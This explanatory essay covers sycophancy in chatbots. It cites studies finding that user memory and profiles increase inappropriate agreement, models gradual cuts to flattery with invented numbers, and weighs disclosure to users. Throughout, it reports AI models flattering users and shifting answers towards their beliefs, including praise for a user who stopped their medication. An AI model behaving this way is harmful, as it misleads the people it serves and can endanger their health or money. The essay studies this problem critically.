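Memory can make a model more flattering without anyone asking for it. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and their colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, about 90 messages each, and compared how models answered with and without this history. A short profile of the user in the model's memory increased agreement most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that the researchers also saw an increase in some models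 when the history was random text unrelated to the user.

In the larger test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted by Willison, that memory had made flattery worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

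What a model remembers about a user could cancel out a gradual cut in flattery. Suppose a model agrees inappropriately 20% of the time, and its developer lowers this by one percentage point every two months. If a new user's profile fills up over a year and adds 7 points, the model will agree inappropriately with that user 21% of the time by the end of the year, slightly more than at the start. The developer's tests, which usually begin with an empty memory, would show a fall to 14%. The developer should therefore repeat each test with realistic profiles.

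Removing all these settings would drive away some users and annoy others. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how MIT researchers separate verbal sycophancy, such as reassurance and flattering language, from numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts towards the user's belief. This distinction suggests that a developer could do better by letting people choose how encouraging the chatbot sounds while keeping its factual judgments the same at every setting. The developer could also lower the top of the range whenever it lowered the default, so that users who prefer the most encouraging setting would still get used to less encouragement.

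### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how pace, adaptation and rivals interact. A developer wants to lower flattery from 100 to 70 while a rival stays at 100. Each user at first expects a level of 100, and after each cut this expectation moves a fraction $a$ of the way to the chatbot's new level. A user leaves if the chatbot's level falls more than 15 below what they expect.

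If each cut has size $d$, the gap just after the latest cut is

$$g_n = (1-a)\,g_{n-1} + d$$

A single cut of 30 produces a gap of 30, and the user leaves at once. With six cuts of 5 and $a = 0.5$, the gap is 5 after the first cut and 7.5 after the second, then rises more and more slowly to 9.8 after the sixth, so the user stays. The result is very different if people adapt slowly or not at all.

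| Share of the gap closed each period | Peak gap with six cuts of 5 | When the user leaves | Fewest equal cuts that keep the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | Never | 4 |
| 0.1 | 23.4 | Fourth cut | 17 |
| 0 | 30 | Fourth cut | No number is enough |

If the cuts went on indefinitely, the gap would level off at $d/a$, so if users adapt half as fast, the steps need to be half as large to keep the gap the same. Waiting longer between cuts also helps, because users who close 10% of the gap in one month close 19% in two.

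Researchers have not measured $a$ for flattery. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of the less friendly chatbots rose over four weeks by about a third of the initial difference from the friendlier ones. If that rate applied to flattery and the developer made one cut a month, the gap would peak at 13.7 and the user would stay. But the three-week trial that varied flattery found no such narrowing, so $a$ could be much lower.

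Whatever $a$ is, the first three cuts of 5 cannot take the gap past 15. A developer could make only these three cuts, then use blind comparisons to check whether its users now like a lower level of flattery. If they don't, further small cuts would only make them leave later.

A user who also talks to the rival adapts less. Suppose expectations move towards the average level of flattery the user gets from both chatbots, and $a$ is 0.5.

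| Share of conversations with the rival | Peak gap with six cuts of 5 | Gap that remains after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0 |
| A quarter | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Half | 19.9 | 15 |

Slower cuts lower the peak but don't reduce the gap that remains. Someone who has more than half of their conversations with the rival will eventually leave, however slowly the developer makes the cuts.

If the rival also goes down to 70, people who use both chatbots can adapt as fully as anyone else, and they have no more-flattering product to switch to. Even if the rival makes each cut one period later, the two chatbots are never more than 5 points apart.

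Developers cannot make users adapt by acting together, though. If $a$ is 0, users stay 30 points below what they want even if every developer makes the same cuts. The example also leaves out saved history, differences between users and improvements in the model, all of which could change the point at which someone leaves.

### The harm done while waiting

Cutting flattery slowly exposes users to more of it overall. If the six cuts are a month apart, users get 25 points more flattery than the final level in the first month, then 20, 15, 10 and 5. That adds up to 75 points, the same as if the developer had waited two and a half months and then made the whole cut at once. Making 17 monthly cuts is equivalent to waiting eight months.

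A sudden cut also has a drawback, because users who leave for the rival are flattered as much as before. If it drives away 10% of users for good, while the six small cuts would keep everyone, then after 25 months those who left will have received as much extra flattery as the gradual approach would have allowed. If the sudden cut drives away 40%, this takes just over six months.

So if few people would leave, a gradual cut mainly protects the company, and a quick one would be better for its users. The case for a gradual cut is stronger if many would leave and not come back. The calculation also gives every point of flattery equal weight, though some kinds are clearly more harmful than others. Developers should immediately stop the most dangerous kinds, like the reply that praised a user for stopping their medication, and gradually reduce milder ones, such as generous praise for an average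 essay.

### Whether to tell users

Food companies often cut salt without announcing it, but shoppers could usually read the amount on the packet, while chatbots have no such label for flattery. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, told LaMontagne that there is little transparency about how developers adjust it.

A developer arguably needs no permission to make its chatbot more honest, because most users never asked for false agreement and many do not know they are getting it. Announcing the change might also backfire, as the reduced-salt label did in the Australian soup experiment.

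But not telling users about the change can mislead them too. Suppose a chatbot calls a business plan excellent in March and mediocre in June. Without an explanation, the user can't tell whether the plan has problems that the chatbot missed or the chatbot has become stricter. Someone who has already borrowed money because of the first answer has good reason to want to know. People also form attachments to a chatbot's manner, as OpenAI acknowledged when it wrote that the default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it".

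Secrecy would also make it easier for a developer to raise flattery again when a rival starts to gain users. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports that Sun and Wang want chatbots to signal when they adapt their answers to the user, and to let users control how much they adapt them.

A developer could be open about reducing flattery without putting a warning in every chat. It could announce the change publicly and publish its scores on the same tests after each release, including any that got worse. When a user asks about work that an earlier version praised, the chatbot could explain that it now judges more strictly and say what it would change in the work.
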